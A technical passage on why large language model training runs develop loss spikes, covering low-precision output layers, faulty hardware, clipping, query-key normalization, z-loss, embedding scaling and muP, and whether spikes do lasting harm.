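### Low precision and faulty hardware

Chen and colleagues distinguish fast spikes, which usually fade, from what they call time-bomb spikes, in which a run looks healthy for most of its length and then deteriorates permanently. They trained two 404-million-parameter models on 96 billion tokens at different learning rates. The losses were nearly identical until the loss at the higher rate stopped falling and began to climb.

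The cause is in the output layer. For each batch, the gradients of this layer sum to zero across the vocabulary, so they cannot shift all the logits in the same direction. But Adam rescales the gradients of rare and common tokens differently, so the updates no longer cancel and the average logit drifts. The drift is faster at higher learning rates and has more time to build up in longer runs.

In exact arithmetic, adding the same number to every logit would be harmless because it leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. But most training uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about three significant decimal digits. Neighbouring numbers in this format are less than 0.01 apart near 1, but 1 apart between 128 and 256, so logits of 200.0 and 200.4 both become 200. This rounding makes the two tokens equally likely, when one should be about 1.5 times as likely as the other.

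To test this explanation, Chen and colleagues changed only the precision of the output layer in a 28-million-parameter model with a learning rate of 0.1. Runs that stored this layer's weights and did its calculations in 16 bits failed first. Runs that stored the weights in 32 bits but calculated in 16 failed later. With full 32-bit precision, all five runs stayed stable to the end. Whether this learning rate was too high therefore depended on the precision. However, these models were tiny, had no weight decay and trained at a far higher learning rate than any large model.

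The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* describes a similar problem at full scale in Poolside's Laguna M.1, which has 225.8 billion parameters. The model's logits drifted strongly upward during training. Several processors shared the work of the output layer, and the software added their gradients in 16-bit numbers. Rounding errors in these sums spread to the rest of the model and destabilized it. Switching the sums to 32 bits solved the problem.

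Poolside also found a machine that was silently producing wrong arithmetic, with gradient norms of up to about a million. The same machine had been used in earlier runs, where smaller activations made the symptoms easy to miss. Changing the learning rate cannot fix such a fault, and rewinding helps only if the team also removes the machine. Poolside finds such machines by regularly checking that all copies of the model have identical weights.

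A third failure, in preliminary experiments, did involve the learning rate. Without a correction that brings Muon's learning rate into line with AdamW's, weight decay acted very differently on the weight matrices and on the other weights. After about 450 billion tokens, too late for a short sweep to catch, the experts in one layer stopped working properly. The problem spread through the first three mixture-of-experts layers until training diverged.

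### Preventing spikes

Gradient clipping limits the influence of any single batch. If the norm of the whole gradient exceeds a threshold $c$, the software shrinks the gradient to that length:

$$g \leftarrow g\cdot\min\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert g\rVert}\right)$$

Gradient clipping takes very little compute. But Adam rescales the gradients after they are clipped, so clipping limits how much a batch can distort Adam's running averages, not how far the weights move. The 375B K2-Horizon model used a clipping threshold of 1.0, which took effect on about 1.5% of steps in the first phase and 0.5% in the second. The model still had many spikes, so clipping is not enough on its own. Without a matching run without clipping, we can't tell how many more spikes there would have been.

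Query-key normalization limits attention scores by rescaling every query and key vector to a standard length before comparing them. For vectors with 128 entries, the scores then cannot exceed about 11 unless trainable multipliers enlarge them. Wortsman and colleagues found that this raised the highest usable learning rate at every model size. At lower rates, it did not change the final loss. It adds a small calculation to every attention layer.

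Moonshot's MuonClip, used for Kimi K2 in 2025, limits attention scores by changing the weights instead. After an update, it checks the largest score $S$ of each head. Only if $S$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$ does it multiply the head's query and key weights by $\sqrt{\tau/S}$. With a threshold of 100 and a score of 400, both sets of weights shrink by half, which brings the score back to 100.

The usual protection for the output layer is z-loss, which Google introduced with PaLM. It adds a penalty to the loss:

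$$10^{-4}\,(\log Z)^2, \qquad Z = \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

where $z_i$ are the logits. The penalty is only 0.0025 when $\log Z$ is 5 but rises to 1 when it is 100. The model can avoid it by shifting all its logits, which doesn't affect its predictions. Wortsman and colleagues found that z-loss prevented the logits from diverging in models without weight decay, and weight decay alone did so in their larger models. Laguna M.1 trained without z-loss, so nothing in its loss function held the drift back.

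Chen and colleagues compared z-loss with two alternatives. One subtracts the average of the output vectors after each step. The other trains the output layer with gradient descent and momentum instead of AdamW, which avoids the uneven rescaling and needs less memory. All three methods prevented time-bomb spikes in the 28-million-parameter model in all five runs. At 0.3, the highest learning rate in the larger sweep, only changing the optimizer kept training stable.

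Computing the output layer in 32 bits also works, but it takes more memory and time than the other options. K2-Horizon has a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, so the logits for one sequence of 8,192 tokens take up 8.2 gigabytes in 32 bits, compared with 4.1 gigabytes in 16.

### Larger embeddings

A model's initial weights can also make it unstable. Takase, Kiyono and colleagues (2023) note in *Spike No More* that spikes tend to follow a sudden growth in the gradient norm. In a common set-up, the embeddings start with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/(5n)}$, where $n$ is the width, or about 0.01 at a width of 4,096. A normalization layer divides its input by this number to bring it to a standard size, so it multiplies the gradient by about 100 in the backward pass. Small initial weights in the rest of the layer offset part of this increase, but the upper limit on the gradient still grows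 with width.

Their remedy is to multiply the embeddings by $\sqrt{n}$, which brings the standard deviation to about 0.6. The original transformer of 2017 did this, but many later implementations dropped it. The change takes a few lines of code and almost no compute. The table shows its effect on a 13-billion-parameter model. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better:

| Embeddings | Learning rate | Perplexity on WikiText | Perplexity on LAMBADA |
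|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0001 | 15.12 | 6.50 |
| Scaled | 0.0001 | 15.25 | 6.53 |
| Ordinary | 0.0003 | Diverged | Diverged |
| Scaled | 0.0003 | 14.47 | 5.97 |

Scaling the embeddings made no real difference at the lower learning rate, but it let the model train at three times that rate, which gave better results. A developer who had seen only the model without scaled embeddings diverge would have blamed the learning rate and lowered it. That would have stopped the divergence but produced a worse model than scaling the embeddings and keeping the higher rate.

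The evidence for other architectural changes is less clear. The K2-Horizon team divided some normalization layers into groups, which limits how large any single output can become, and reports that this made training much more stable across a range of sizes. But the 7B model, which had four such groups, still needed 43 rollbacks.

### What muP does for stability

muP is meant to keep the best learning rate constant across model sizes, which is a different aim from keeping training stable. Wortsman and colleagues found that a simplified version of muP did keep the best rate steady, but it didn't lower the loss or widen the range of rates that worked. The models still needed query-key normalization at high rates. Adding muP's rules for the output layer and attention scores brought no measurable improvement at the largest size.

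muP can help indirectly. It prevents the mistake of using a small model's rate for the hidden layers of a much wider one, and its higher embedding rate removed an instability that Kalra and Barkeshli had found under the standard parametrization. But under muP, the gradients of hidden layers in a wide model can fall below a fixed $\epsilon$, which is how the chain reaction described by Molybog and colleagues begins. Lowering $\epsilon$ with width may therefore matter for stability as well as for transfer.

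Learning-rate transfer and stability can also conflict. Both Lingle and Blake et al. removed the trainable multipliers from normalization layers because the learning rate transferred better without them. Chen et al. found that the same multipliers greatly reduced fast spikes in five matched pairs of runs with 162-million-parameter models. Those models were trained at high learning rates and without muP, so the conflict may not arise in ordinary use. Still, a team that removes the multipliers should test stability as well as transfer.

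### Runs reported as free of spikes

DeepSeek reported that it trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens without a rollback or an irrecoverable loss spike. Moonshot made the stronger claim that it trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens with no loss spikes at all.

DeepSeek's statement could be true even if its run had many spikes that faded by themselves, as nearly all spikes did in K2-Horizon's 3.7B model. Moonshot's claim depends on what counts as a spike. By the definition used for K2-Horizon, a single-step jump in loss from 0.89 to 0.96 would count, but few people would notice it on a chart of the whole run. To compare the claims, someone would have to apply one definition to the loss at every step of each run.

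A run without spikes doesn't show which measure prevented them. Moonshot did not train a second full-size Kimi K2 without MuonClip for comparison, which would have doubled the cost. Poolside reports that Laguna XS.2 had no further stability problems after Laguna M.1, but the reason is similarly unclear. XS.2 used the lessons from M.1, but it also had a seventh of the parameters and a different learning-rate schedule and form of attention.

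### Whether a surviving spike does harm

Most teams leave brief spikes alone. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes the predecessor of the K2-Horizon models, reports that the team let training continue after narrow spikes but rolled back wide ones, because wide spikes sometimes lowered scores on later tests. The Ling team draws the same distinction in *Every FLOP Counts*. Neither team reports how many steps a spike must last to become harmful.

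Small experiments suggest that a spike's effect on test loss matters as well as its duration. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) trained a transformer on 1,800 short sequences and compared the training and test loss before and after each spike. Some spikes had no lasting effect. Others were followed by better test results when the model had been memorizing its training examples. After a third kind, the training loss continued to fall but the test loss stopped improving, a harm that a team watching only the training loss would have missed. The improvement seen after some spikes is less relevant to language models that see most of their text only once, since they have less opportunity to memorize it.

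Takase and colleagues compared larger models with and without spikes. At 1.7 billion parameters, the ordinary model had a perplexity of 22.58 on WikiText, while the one with scaled embeddings, which had no spikes, reached 21.29. At 350 million parameters, where spikes were less frequent, the difference was much smaller (30.03 versus 29.86). This is consistent with spikes doing lasting damage, but the scaled embeddings could also have improved learning in other ways.

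By contrast, K2-Horizon's 7B model kept 403 spikes, more than any other model in the family, yet its loss curve nearly matched those of the three models that shared its recipe. However, the team had divided each model's losses by its own final loss, so the comparison would not show whether the spikes had raised the 7B model's loss by the same percentage throughout.

A direct test would start two runs from the same checkpoint, only one of which spikes, and then continue both on the same data. Rewinding often produces such a pair by accident, when a replay passes the difficult steps without a spike. But the team then stops the branch that spiked, to save compute for the final model. In the K2-Horizon example from step 84,114, that branch ended after 433 steps with its loss still above normal, too early to tell whether it would have caught up.
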